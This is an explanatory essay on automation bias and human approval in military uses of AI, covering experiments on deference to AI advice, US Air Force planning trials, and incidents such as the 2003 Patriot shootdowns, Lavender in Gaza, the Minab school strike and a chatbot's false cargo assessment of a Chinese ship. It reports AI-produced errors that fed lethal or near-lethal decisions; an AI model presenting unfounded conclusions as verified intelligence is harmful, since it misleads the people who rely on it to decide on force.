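The largest military-themed experiment on automation bias surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, taught participants to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones by features such as the shape of the tail. After five practice rounds, participants had 7 or 10 seconds to identify each of ten more aircraft. In most rounds, an adviser described as either a human analyst or an AI algorithm then gave its own answer, and participants could change theirs. The experimenters randomly decided whether the adviser was right.

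Reliance on the AI rose and then fell as people's background in AI increased, a combined measure of knowledge, familiarity and experience. The estimated chance of switching after AI advice was 20% for people with the least background, 25% for those in the middle and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn explain this as a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which a little knowledge makes people overconfident.

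However, the curve shows how often people switched, and switching was sometimes right. Participants also did little better than guessing, averaging 2.65 correct answers in five practice rounds when chance would have given 2.5. People who can't tell the aircraft apart have a decent reason to take advice, so some of the apparent bias may be sensible doubt about their own judgment.

Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 civilians from the earlier survey who were also 25 or younger and had been to university. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the answer themselves, the cadets switched to a wrong AI answer in 3.9% of trials and the civilians in 9.0%. When only trials with wrong advice were counted, the rates were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for civilians, after adjusting for differences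 such as age and practice scores.

That is encouraging, but it doesn't show that military education caused the difference. The civilians took the survey in 2022, three years before the cadets, and public experience of AI changed a lot in between. Background in AI also didn't predict errors in the adjusted comparison, which weakens the idea that the cadets' greater knowledge of AI protected them. That result is hard to reconcile with the curve in the earlier study.

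Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials, and infer that aversion is much more common than automation bias. The figure looks too high because it seems to count trials in which participants kept a correct first answer that already matched the AI's advice, which is not aversion. If 236 cadets each did five easier rounds and four of the nine possible conditions included AI advice, there would be about 524 trials with AI advice. The paper's total is 516, so it seems to include nearly all of them. The experiment did not test errors of omission, because participants could revise an answer only after receiving advice.

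### Drone strikes and random advice

In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) found far more deference. Participants saw eight aerial images for about two-thirds of a second each, marked with a symbol for enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol. Participants said whether it had been marked as enemies or civilians, heard a robot's opinion, answered again and decided whether to fire a missile. The instructions included a reminder that mistakes could kill children. The robot introduced itself as fallible, and its opinions were random.

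The first experiment tested 135 people in a laboratory. When the robot disagreed with them, they reversed their identification 58% of the time. Their first answers were right in 72% of trials, but after a disagreement their accuracy fell to 54%. In the second experiment, 423 people online reversed their identification in 67% of disagreements, and their accuracy fell from 65% to 41%. Whether the robot looked human made little difference. People changed their answers 65% of the time even with a plain machine that showed its verdict in a text box.

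"Overtrust" may be too harsh a word for this. Participants never learned whether they or the robot had been right, so they couldn't directly discover that its advice was worthless. They were unsure of their own memory, and in the second experiment they rated the robot as more capable at the task than themselves. Their accuracy still suffered. An operator who can't find out for weeks who was inside a building has the same difficulty judging a machine's advice.

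Neither experiment included a human adviser giving random opinions, so the results don't show whether participants trusted machines in particular or tended to defer to advisers in general. *Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025) compared robot and human assistants in a study of 62 US military cadets. For three months, 41 cadets worked with a robot assistant in command-and-control exercises and 21 worked with a human one. The cadets then faced a wartime dilemma that set soldiers' lives against civilians'. After the assistant advised minimising total deaths, which in this dilemma meant sacrificing civilians, 49% of the cadets with a robot assistant and 48% of those with a human one changed their answers.

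When the assistant then gave the opposite advice, 28 of the 30 cadets who had moved changed their answers again. The groups were small enough that the experiment could have missed a modest difference between robot and human, and no group answered twice without advice. But the similar results for robot and human are consistent with the aircraft experiment, in which cadets switched about as often for a human analyst as for an algorithm. If people defer to any adviser that seems competent, the special problem with machines is mainly that one program can give the same mistaken advice to every headquarters that uses it.

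### What makes people trust more or less

Skill at the task protects people from bad machine advice better than general confidence about technology does. In Horowitz and Kahn's survey, participants who got every practice round wrong later switched their answers after AI advice more than 25% of the time, compared with 18% for those with perfect scores. In the drone experiments, people who kept their first answer when the robot disagreed had rated their confidence in it at about 66 out of 100, compared with about 50 for those who switched. Such confidence is useful only if it matches ability, because an officer who is sure but wrong will also reject good advice.

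How a system is described also affects how much people follow it. The West Point cadets switched nearly twice as often when the survey described the adviser as extensively tested as when it said the adviser was still in testing. This is sensible if the description is true, but in the experiment "tested" advisers were wrong as often as the others. In the larger survey, the description mattered mostly to people who already trusted AI more than average.

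The 2024 review found no significant effect from showing people a confidence score or an explanation, which designers often hope will help them judge each case. In the 2026 update, explanations were associated with larger gains over people working alone, so explanations from generative AI may be more useful, or at least more persuasive. A confidence score can help a reviewer only if it is lower when the machine is wrong.

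Heavy workload leaves less attention for checking, which matters for an officer supervising ten drones. The effect of fatigue is less obvious. A 2025 study of undersea threat detection, *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing*, tested software that marks possible targets for an operator. Alert participants did no better with the software than without it. When tired, participants using the software maintained their detection performance but became more confident in their false alarms. Their trust in the software fell with fatigue or continued use, so fatigue doesn't simply make people defer more to a machine.

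Harder rounds in the nine-country survey raised switching by about three percentage points, but they combined tighter time limits with aircraft whose features were hidden, so the effect of time pressure alone is unknown. Horowitz and Kahn treat that effect as established by earlier research. The reasoning is that accepting an answer takes a second while checking one may take minutes, so people facing a deadline drop the checking first.

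### The Air Force's planning experiments

The US Air Force has tested planning software with serving personnel since April 2025, in a series called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming). Air Force Research Laboratory's *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* describes the first sprint as a two-week event in Las Vegas where operators and developers built prototype tools together. Breaking Defense (2025) reports that the Air Force claimed a seven-fold gain in speed with no more mistakes than people made.

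The second experiment, later in 2025, involved matching weapons and aircraft to targets. TWZ's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* reports that the software took about eight seconds to produce ten plans, while a human team took 16 minutes to produce three. Two companies' programs each generated more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy* reports that the software was about as accurate as people. Henley (2025) reports that the machines generated 30 times as many options as human-only teams.

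Major General Robert Claude, the Space Force's representative on the project, was less enthusiastic about the results. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI* quotes him telling a conference in September 2025 that the software's plans "weren't necessarily completely viable". The errors were subtle, such as choosing the wrong kind of sensor for the weather. His account and the official one can both be right if the human plans had many faults too.

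In one case described in the Air Force's release, a single adjustment would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70% to over 90%. At 70%, a batch of 6,000 solutions would contain 1,800 invalid ones. Somebody has to find them, and if their faults are as subtle as a poorly chosen sensor, that work could use up much of the time the software saved.

In the third experiment, held in September 2025, personnel from the United States, Canada and Britain faced problems such as planning an airstrike or protecting a drifting Navy ship. They took about 19 minutes to produce a plan, and 48% of their plans were viable and tactically valid. The best software produced plans in under a minute, and 97% were valid. These figures come from the Air Force's own account, Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management*.

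The Air Force both ran the project and scored the plans. The comparison sets the best of several programs against people in general. A fairer one would use the best human team or the average program. Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the project, listed further caveats in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026). The organisers had deliberately chosen unfamiliar problems and put the participants under stress. Everyone received about 20 pages of briefing material, which the software retained better than people did. The company behind the winning program had also cleaned up the data and translated the written guidance for the program beforehand.

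Ohlund added that none of the six companies' tools was ready for operations, and that generating plans is one of 13 steps in producing a plan that a force can carry out. The 97% is therefore good evidence that software with well-prepared data can draft plans quickly, but weaker evidence that it plans better than a staff on familiar ground.

The published scores compare people with software, but Henley gives no separate score for people working with the software. One participant, First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, called some of the output "80% solutions" and a good starting point. That describes a useful division of labour, but it doesn't show whether Nguyen's finished plans were better than the best program's.

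If the true figures are close to 97% and 48%, the earlier findings give reason to doubt that human changes would improve the average plan. Rejecting a few good plans would do little harm, since the software can make more. It would be more serious if an officer stopped checking after a long run of good plans and approved one of the three bad ones in every hundred.

In *USAF Sees Faster Decision-Making Speed in MASH ABMS Test*, Host (2026) reported quicker decisions and better teaming in a related experiment. In *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment*, Edwards (2026) reported another round in the series in September 2026. According to Executive Gov, the software also ranks plans, usually with reasons. An officer who picks from a ranked list is choosing among fixed options, and human-machine teams have tended to do worse on that kind of task.

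### From a screen to a war

Holbrook and colleagues warn that their task "bears no resemblance to real-world military threat-detection procedures". Their participants had only a fading memory of an image to consult. A targeting analyst may have other sensors, colleagues, a lawyer and sometimes hours to decide, which should make it easier to resist a bad recommendation. Trained people may also be better at the task, as the cadets were.

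In another respect, the experiments may understate the danger. Their advisers were wrong about half the time, and a system that bad would probably not stay in service. With a good system, operators might see weeks of correct answers before an error, and by then they would have little reason to keep checking. Because the experiments could overstate the danger in some ways and understate it in others, neither the cadets' 4% nor the online participants' 67% is a usable estimate for a headquarters. The finding most likely to apply there is that people defer when they doubt their own judgement and the adviser seems competent.

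Civilians at a screen also know that nobody will die. Holbrook's participants were less willing to reverse an identification of civilians than one of enemies, so the framing had some effect. But it can't reproduce fear, months of poor sleep, or the knowledge that hesitation may get one's own soldiers killed.

The Air Force's experiments used military personnel and realistic pressure, but the programs worked from a tidy set of facts, and people supplied the weather by hand as part of the scenario. Probasco and colleagues point out that AI systems tend to fail in settings that differ from their training, and that few tactical models other than physics-based ones have been adequately validated. An enemy has good reason to create such differences with decoys, jamming and false reports. The judges in Las Vegas could assess whether a plan looked sound on the information given, but not how it would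 fare after the enemy moved its radars.

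## What happened when human approval was the safeguard?

Real operations have the pressure that experiments lack. In the four cases below, a machine supplied or processed much of the information behind an attack or a raid, and people still had a say before it went ahead. The cases came to light because something went wrong, so they can't show how often approval works. Official inquiries published findings about the first case, but most of the public information about the other three comes from unnamed officers and officials.

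### Patriot batteries in Iraq, 2003

The Patriot is an American air-defence system that tracks aircraft and missiles by radar and fires interceptors at them. Its crew can let it fire automatically or decide themselves whether to fire. On 23 March 2003, in the first days of the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery near the Kuwaiti border detected a British Tornado jet returning to base. The software compared the jet's flight path with stored profiles and classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars.

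The crew was supposed to make sure that the track was hostile, mainly through "identification friend or foe", in which a friendly aircraft answers a coded radio query. The Tornado didn't answer, probably because its equipment had failed. The British Ministry of Defence's board of inquiry reported in 2004 that the crew had about a minute to decide. The battery's own communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew had no wider picture of the aircraft in the area. The crew fired and killed both men on board the Tornado, Kevin Main and David Williams.

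The board found that the software's criteria were too broad, because they covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, not just those Iraq might have. Training had also taught the crew to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. If the crew had held fire, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed.

On 2 April another battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Nathan White. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger, reconstructs the event in his 2018 book *Army of None*. The system displayed a ballistic missile that did not exist. The battery's headquarters ordered it to bring its launchers from standby to ready, intending only to prepare for a shot. But the battery was in automatic mode, so it fired as soon as the launchers were ready.

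In 2005, the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance and described its operating method as largely automatic and suited to heavy missile attacks. In Iraq, however, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, while Patriot engaged nine ballistic missiles. With so many more flights than missiles, even a classifier that mistook only one flight in 10,000 for a missile would produce about four false alarms alongside the nine real missiles.

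The board called for more operator involvement, with new software, displays and training to support it. John Hawley, an Army engineering psychologist who had worked on Patriot since the 1970s, helped the Army work out what had gone wrong. In *Patriot Wars*, a 2017 paper for a Washington think tank, he argued that people are poor at watching an automatic system for long periods and then stepping in at the right moment. The Army had treated automation as a reason to train crews less, even though supervising it takes more expertise. Hawley thought the Army had still not fully absorbed this lesson 14 years later.

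### Lavender in Gaza

In April 2024 the Israeli-Palestinian outlet +972 Magazine published an investigation by Yuval Abraham into Lavender, based on interviews with six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. They said that Lavender scored almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be a militant, using data such as phone contacts and membership of chat groups. In the first weeks of the war that began in October 2023, it marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants.

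An officer had to approve each name before an attack, but according to these sources the officer did not have to examine the intelligence behind it. One officer said that a check took about 20 seconds and mostly meant confirming that the target was a man, since Hamas's military wing has no women. Listening to a recording of the target's voice was enough to confirm this. Commanders had approved using Lavender's lists after staff checked a sample of several hundred names and found about 90% of them correct.

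If the 10% error rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people were not militants. The known mistakes included police and civil defence workers, militants' relatives, men who shared a militant's name, and people who had a militant's old phone. Most of these people would have been men, so checking the target's sex would rarely have caught the mistake. Keating notes that +972's sources described their own role as a "rubber stamp".

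The error rate also doesn't count bystanders. The sources said the army often bombed marked men at home and, in the first weeks, allowed 15 to 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant.

The Israeli military denied the central claim. It said that it doesn't use an AI system that identifies militants or predicts whether someone is one, that Lavender is a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, and that analysts must examine each target independently. Both sides therefore agree that Lavender exists and that officers used it, but they disagree about whether it produced lists of people to attack and how much checking took place. The accounts may differ partly because the military described its rules, while the officers described what they did. The 20-second and 10% figures come from the officers' testimony, and no outside body has been able to check them.

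The military rejected the account and announced no changes in response. One of the officers said that the mass bombing of junior militants stopped after a week or two, mainly to save bombs.

### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US war with Iran, American missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern town of Minab, next to a Revolutionary Guard naval base. The strike killed more than 150 people, most of them children. A UN mission counted 157 deaths and said there were grounds to believe the strike was a war crime, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Iranian state media put the toll at 168 children and 14 adults.

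*How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that the campaign struck more than 1,000 targets in its first 24 hours with the help of Maven. Military Times, citing the Washington Post, says the software generated hundreds of strike coordinates in that time. Sources disagree on whether Maven picked out the school. Bloomberg reported that Maven recommended the site, but officials told The New York Times (2026) that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error. They said officers at US Central Command, which ran the war, had created the coordinates from outdated Defense Intelligence Agency data.

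In *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026), former officers gave a similar account. They thought the compound had probably been on a target list that analysts compiled over decades, and said the military mostly uses AI to find unknown or moving targets. These accounts conflict less than they seem to, because people can put a building into a database years before a war and software can still move it to the top of the list on the day of a strike.

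Several groups should have caught the mistake. A former senior defence official said in Reader Supported News' *Trump Relied on Unverified Intelligence to Blame Iran for Deadly School Strike* that specialists designate a building as a target under layers of oversight, but may not look at it again until someone considers a strike. Officers at Central Command must then check what the intelligence agencies send them, using recent satellite images if the entry is old. According to Albergotti, this last review normally happens 24 to 48 hours before the strike.

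Civilian-harm teams also help confirm that targets are military sites, but Michigan Public (2026) reports that Hegseth had cut these teams by 90%. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) summarises a Bloomberg investigation that found Central Command's own team had shrunk from ten people to one. No civilian-harm official reviewed the Minab site before the strike.

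The reviewers were working from a database entry that labelled the building as a military target. Other evidence contradicted the label. The New York Times found that a fence separating the school from the base had gone up between 2013 and 2016. Satellite images also showed three public entrances, a sports field, and walls painted blue and pink. Bloomberg reported that one analyst noticed the changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system that wasn't connected to the main database. The school also appeared in Iranian business listings.

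The reviewers also had little time. The order for a large opening attack came in the last days of February, and staff used Maven to cut hours of work on target lists to minutes. Two Israeli officials told The Washington Post (2026) that nobody had cross-checked this target with the Israeli military, which was also fighting in the war.

The New York Times reported in March that a preliminary military inquiry had found the United States responsible and traced the strike to the outdated data. Unnamed sources told CNN that senior commanders knew the intelligence might be out of date. The platform for developing targets had alerts prompting staff to verify old intelligence again, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). Two sources told Cohen, in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to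 strike*, that commanders bypassed the warnings for "expediency".

Bloomberg's sources emphasized the software's role more. They said some Central Command staff had expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence, and that it didn't for Minab. This is compatible with CNN's account. An alert about a file's age would appear on every old file, and a list of 1,000 targets may have contained many of them. The alert also wouldn't show what had changed at a particular site, such as the addition of a playground.

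The full findings are still secret. Cohen reports that the investigating officer submitted a first version in April and that Central Command held on to it. By early July, nobody had ordered the detailed intelligence review that normally follows a notable strike. A US official told Cohen that the independent investigation replaced that review and the failures went back years. In July, more than 120 days after the strike, the administration had not directly accepted blame, according to the Associated Press (2026). Admiral Cooper, the head of Central Command, later testified only that the incident "correlated" with a US attack.

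Old data and skipped checks are the best-supported explanation. Maven probably contributed most by making such a fast campaign possible, although if Bloomberg is right, some staff also relied on it for a check it did not perform. In October the retired general David Petraeus said he believed that a person had made the final decision. That is probably true, but it does little to defend the procedure.

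The Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a congressional body, held a hearing on these issues on 16 September 2026. Its notice, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), lists witnesses from Amnesty International USA, Human Rights Watch and three research institutions. According to Oliverio, witnesses told Congress that day that human approval may not be enough to keep control over AI-enabled decisions. The school strike had made that a practical concern for Congress, and more than 120 Democratic members had already written to Hegseth to ask how the military used AI in choosing targets.

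Six days later Bloomberg reported that Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir had made dozens of changes to Maven. According to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), which relays the report, the software can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is military or civilian. The military also added more publicly available information and tightened its procedures for refreshing planned targets before a strike.

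These changes address the error at Minab directly, since comparing old and new images might have exposed it. But Maven still can't correct outdated entries in the military's authoritative databases. Palantir says it "is not responsible for the underlying data". Automation bias is also a risk, since some staff reportedly relied on Maven to catch stale intelligence even before it had these functions. The reported changes do not include rebuilding the civilian-harm team.

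### The Chinese ship

In spring 2026, during the same war, an analyst at US Special Operations Command asked an AI chatbot about a Chinese ship in the Middle East. CNN revealed the episode in September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026). According to *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026), the analyst supplied intelligence related to the ship's manifest. The chatbot reportedly combined public information with classified intercepts and concluded that the ship was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst then used AI again to write up the conclusion as a standard intelligence report.

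The analyst should have compared the chatbot's answer with the intelligence it came from. The officers who planned to board the ship should have asked how the analyst knew what was in the cargo. But the report they received was in the usual format, which apparently made it look like ordinary intelligence work. Some readers may not have known that a chatbot was involved, and it's unclear how long any of them had to examine the report.

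The military began preparing to intercept the ship. Armed personnel were getting ready to board and aircraft were in the air when officials looked more closely at the underlying intelligence. They found that the chatbot had misidentified the cargo, and they called off the operation. CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying.

This account comes from four unnamed people, and neither the Pentagon nor the regional special operations headquarters answered CNN's questions. One source said the episode "almost started a war", which is that person's judgement about what China would have done. But the basic sequence is plausible. Unlike in the other cases, a human check stopped the operation, because officials went back to the evidence instead of rereading the report.

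No specific remedy has become public. CNN reported in September that different parts of the military and the intelligence agencies still used different systems and safety procedures, with no single standard for verifying AI-generated information.

### Would people have made the same mistakes without AI?

People have attacked the wrong targets for as long as there have been wars, so it's fair to ask whether AI deserves much of the blame. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ray Ramos (2026) describes a 27-hour firefight in the mountains of eastern Afghanistan in August 2009, when he led a US Army Ranger platoon. About 20 hours in, intercepted radio messages showed that the enemy was tracking the patrol and closing in. Snipers with powerful scopes reported enemy movement, and a machine-gun team confirmed it. Ramos gave permission to fire, but the platoon fired on the wrong location, and two Rangers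 were wounded.

No AI was involved, and Ramos had several sources that agreed. But the sources may not have been independent, because soldiers who have just heard that the enemy is approaching are more likely to assume any movement is the enemy.

Jacquelyn Schneider of Stanford University's Hoover Institution, a former Air Force intelligence officer, made a similar point about the Chinese ship. "Before AI, we always had bad intel officers," she told Keating. Such officers don't tell colleagues how uncertain their information is, or even ask where it came from.

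The closest precedent for Minab also involved only people. In 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three Chinese citizens. The CIA had used outdated maps and mistaken the building for the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency. The New York Times notes that the military's planners assumed the CIA had verified the site. At Minab too, the people at each stage seem to have relied on those at an earlier stage to check the target.

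Albergotti argues that AI would have been unlikely to make the Minab error, since a closer look at satellite images or a simple internet search could have revealed the school. Ramos similarly thinks that software that combined the sensor feeds and flagged contradictions might have changed the outcome in 2009.

These examples are good evidence that such mistakes can happen without AI, but not that AI makes no difference. Schneider herself said that AI makes it "so much easier to be confident" in an assessment while hiding more of where the data came from. AI also increases the number of decisions. Ramos had to judge one location, whereas Central Command had to check more than 1,000 targets for a single day. If the share of bad targets stays the same, the number of mistaken strikes rises in proportion to the total number of strikes.

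Much depends on whether forces use the software to look for reasons to strike a building or reasons not to, since the same program can do either. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, a witness at the September hearing, told O'Connor that militaries are mainly using these systems to generate as many valuable targets as possible. The changes to Maven are a step towards using them to find reasons not to strike.

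Ramos supports software that informs a decision but opposes letting it make one in close combat on the ground, where a figure in a window might be hanging out laundry or preparing to shoot. Ramos is more willing to consider autonomous weapons in open sky, where there is less clutter. That distinction is reasonable in general, but the Patriot shootings show that software can misidentify aircraft even in an uncluttered sky. The Tornado had few objects near it to confuse the radar, and the software misidentified it from its flight path alone.

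### What the people approving lacked

In all four cases people could say no, but they lacked time, information that didn't come through the same system, or a reason to doubt what they saw. The table shows how this varied. The Lavender row follows the unnamed officers' account, which the Israeli military denies, and the last two rows rely partly on unnamed sources.

| Case | Time to check | Independent information | Doubt |
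|---|---|---|---|
| Patriot and the Tornado | About a minute | No reply from the aircraft and no wider air picture | Training encouraged trust in the system |
| Lavender | About 20 seconds | Intelligence files existed, but officers didn't have to read them | Commanders knew of the errors and accepted them |
| Minab | Normally a day or two, but the opening attack was rushed | Satellite images, an analyst's note and public listings, none of them in the target entry | Commanders bypassed warnings about old data |
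| Chinese ship | Unclear | The underlying intelligence | Arose only after aircraft had taken off |

More time alone would have helped the Patriot crew, because the Tornado's changing path would probably have corrected the classification. It would have done little for an officer whose only task was to confirm that a voice was male. At Minab, an extra hour would have helped only if someone had used it to compare the database entry with current images.

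Commanders reportedly knew that a tenth of Lavender's names were wrong and that the Iranian target data was old, and they went ahead anyway. Automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too much, can't explain those decisions, because commanders who accept a known error rate are deciding how many mistakes to tolerate. The officer who approves a single target has little power to change that decision.

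## Do weapons extend human thinking or replace it?

The argument that weapons extend human thinking is based on decisions people make before any particular strike. Commanders who accept a known error rate decide how far their force will rely on a machine, and designers, intelligence analysts and planners make many other decisions. On this view, a weapon's apparent decision is a human decision that the weapon carries out later.

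### The case for extension

The Harpy is an Israeli drone that dives on enemy radars. Long before launch, people studied radar signals and judged which ones belonged to air defences. Engineers turned that judgement into a rule for matching signals. Planners chose the search area, and a commander decided that the radars there were worth attacking. The drone has no purpose of its own, whereas a sentry ordered to fire on any vehicle that passes a barrier has fears and perhaps doubts about the order. The drone may therefore carry out its commander's thinking more faithfully than the sentry would.

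Chinese military writers have developed this argument in debating "intelligentised warfare", their term for war built around AI. Ma Rongsheng states it most directly in a 2019 article in PLA Daily, the newspaper of China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA). Ma writes that intelligent weapons don't make people less important, because some human functions are now built into the weapons, which extend the brain as well as the limbs. Ma expects combat between machines to replace much of the fighting between people, but holds that people will still be decisive, though in a different way.

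Other Chinese writers apply the idea to particular equipment. Hu and Wang (2020), in *更加逼真地预演战争* ("Rehearsing war more realistically"), want staff officers to treat simulation software as an extension of the brain, as easy to pick up as a calculator or scratch paper. A PLA Daily article (2023) describes uncrewed vehicles as partners and extended "arms" of crewed ones. Another PLA Daily article, from New Year's Eve 2024, favours a model in which "humans plan and AI executes", according to The Star's *China's military warns that AI cannot replace human decision-making on battlefield* (2025).

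Software that learns from data is harder to describe as a human plan. Liu (2025), a scholar at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, offers an answer in *自动社会机械大脑* ("The automatic social mechanical brain"), which is about AI in general, not weapons. Liu calls writing and computers "social brains" because they hold intelligence that people have built up together. Unlike a book, a computer can produce new results automatically, but Liu argues that these results are still human social intelligence.

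Ma's wording obscures the difference between moving a function into a weapon and extending a person's brain. A person who hands over a function no longer performs it. Ma's claim is also based more on doctrine than on evidence about AI. Mao Zedong wrote in 1938 that people, not things, decide wars, and Ma supports the same point with a line from Friedrich Engels about guns that don't move by themselves.

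Jia (2020) argues in *现代化战争中的人和装备* ("People and equipment in modern war") that calling people "the decisive factor" may be harmless as abstract philosophy but is laughable as practical science until somebody specifies which people. The question matters for the Tornado that a Patriot battery shot down in 2003. The battery's crew hadn't chosen the software's overly broad criteria and, with a minute to decide, couldn't change them, so the weapon extended its designers' thinking but not the crew's.

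Chinese writers also disagree about whether people will keep the leading role. *The PLA and Intelligent Warfare* (Pollpeter and Kerrigan, 2021), which draws on articles by Chinese writers, reports that the PLA is planning for a battlefield dominated by AI and autonomy. An article in PLA Daily (2020) contrasts "human in the loop" warfare with a future "data in the loop" warfare, in which people only assist with sifting information and recognising patterns. *PLA's Perception about the Impact of AI on Military Affairs* (Iida, 2022) describes an expectation that officers and AI will normally make decisions together. Takagi (2025) read about 370 articles on military theory from 2023 for *Is the PLA Overestimating the Potential of Artificial Intelligence?* Some of the writers insist that people will always decide wars, while others expect AI to dominate battlefield decisions and use tactics that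 "defy human common sense".

In March 2026 Jiang Bin, a spokesman for China's defence ministry, answered a question about American use of AI in Venezuela and Iran by warning against letting algorithms hold the power of life and death, according to Tencent News' *人工智能军事应用应坚持由人主导、防止失控* ("People must lead in military uses of AI"). His warning makes sense only if a machine can take a decision away from people. On this view, armed forces have to ensure that weapons continue to extend human thinking, because not every weapon does so automatically.

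### Otto's notebook

"The Extended Mind" (1998), by the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers, argues that objects outside the body can be part of a person's mind, though it doesn't discuss weapons. Clark and Chalmers imagine Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes down whatever he needs to remember in a notebook. To visit the Museum of Modern Art in New York, he looks up the address in his notebook and walks to 53rd Street. Inga, whose memory is good, recalls the address and walks there too. Most people would agree that Inga believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before she recalled the address. Clark and Chalmers conclude that Otto also believed it before he looked it up, and that the notebook held his belief.

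Under what philosophers call the parity principle, something outside the head counts as part of thinking if it does a job that people would readily call thinking if it happened inside the head. The principle applies to processes as well as stored facts. For example, Tetris players turn the falling blocks on the screen to see where they fit, which does the same job as turning them in the imagination but takes about 300 milliseconds instead of about 1,000.

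An analyst who searches a video for missile launchers is thinking, so by the parity principle, software that does the same search could be part of somebody's mind. But parity alone would count too many things as part of a mind, including every book in a library. Clark and Chalmers therefore set three conditions that Otto's notebook meets. He always has it with him, he can easily get at its contents, and he trusts them without further thought. Clark and Chalmers are less confident about a fourth condition, that Otto once consciously accepted the information and wrote it down for that reason.

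| Condition | Otto's notebook | Target-recommending system | Loitering munition in flight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant availability | Otto carries it everywhere | Mostly holds in a headquarters, but fails when the network does | Fails if there is no radio link |
| Easy access | He turns to the page | Holds for the list of targets, but often fails for the evidence behind it | Fails, although planners could read the settings before launch |
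| Ready endorsement | He trusts it without checking | Holds, sometimes too well | Fails, because it attacks without showing anyone a result |
| Past endorsement | He accepted the address and wrote it down | Fails for a target that the software has just proposed | Holds for the type of target and the area, but not for the particular target |

Clark and Chalmers don't require a perfect connection, since people also lose the use of their faculties when they sleep or get drunk. But an enemy will try to jam a network just when commanders need it most, so outages won't be random.

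Access is a problem because an officer may read a recommendation in a second but need hours to go through the evidence behind it, whereas Otto needs only the address in his notebook. Hu and Wang notice a related limitation in simulation software, which is easy to use only if somebody has defined the framework of the problem in advance.

The third condition, that the person trusts the tool uncritically, causes the most trouble for anyone who finds the theory reassuring. Officers who said they approved each of Lavender's names in about 20 seconds easily met it. The same trust that makes a notebook work like memory is automation bias when officers place it in targeting software. Even if the software does become part of an officer's mind, the officer may still be thinking carelessly.

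Clark and Chalmers also imagine a "Twin Otto", whose notebook gives the wrong street for the museum and who therefore has a false belief. The database entry for the school in Minab was likewise a false record that staff treated as knowledge. The analyst who noticed the changes in 2019 had recorded them elsewhere.

The munition meets the condition of past endorsement better than the headquarters software does. The commander who launched it had already accepted attacks on that type of radar in that area, whereas an officer reading a recommendation has usually not accepted beforehand that this particular man is a militant. In this respect, the munition is closer to Otto's notebook than the software is, even though the munition attacks without further approval and the software's recommendations require it.

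Fred Adams and Kenneth Aizawa, two leading critics of the extended mind, object that being connected to a mind doesn't make something part of it. They mock the inference with a riddle in which a pencil thinks that two plus two equals four because it is coupled to a mathematician. In their view, thinking involves meanings that don't depend on anyone else's conventions, whereas the words in Otto's notebook have meaning only because people use them in a certain way. Similarly, an entry in a munition's list of signals stands for "air defence" only because an engineer labelled it that way.

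Clark has replied that the claim is about the system Otto and his notebook form together, and that nobody thinks the notebook has thoughts by itself. This reply is more convincing in the case of Otto, who consults his notebook all day, than in the case of a commander whose munition flew out of contact an hour ago.

Much of the case for extension holds despite this objection. A weapon can carry the results of human thinking without doing any thinking, as a printed railway timetable does. But if a bridge collapses, the timetable will still list the trains that a planner would stop. Thinking includes noticing that a case differs from the ones people had in mind, and that can't always be done in advance.

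### Centaurs and minotaurs

Who directs whom matters more to a commander than where a mind ends. In *The Human Element in Robotic Warfare*, Scharre (2015) wants people to lead human-machine teams called "centaurs", after the mythical half-human, half-horse creature. The model comes from "advanced chess", in which a player uses a program to try out moves. World champion Garry Kasparov promoted it after losing to IBM's Deep Blue. Scharre wrote that such teams played better than people or machines alone. He expected people to remain in command of missions because machine intelligence is brittle and fails badly outside the conditions it was built for.

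The chess analogy is weaker than it used to be, because programs now play so well that a human partner rarely improves their play. This matches the finding of Vaccaro and colleagues that human-machine teams tend to do worse than the machine alone when the machine is better than the person. The point about brittleness is still stronger, because an enemy can change the conditions of a war in ways that a chess opponent can't.

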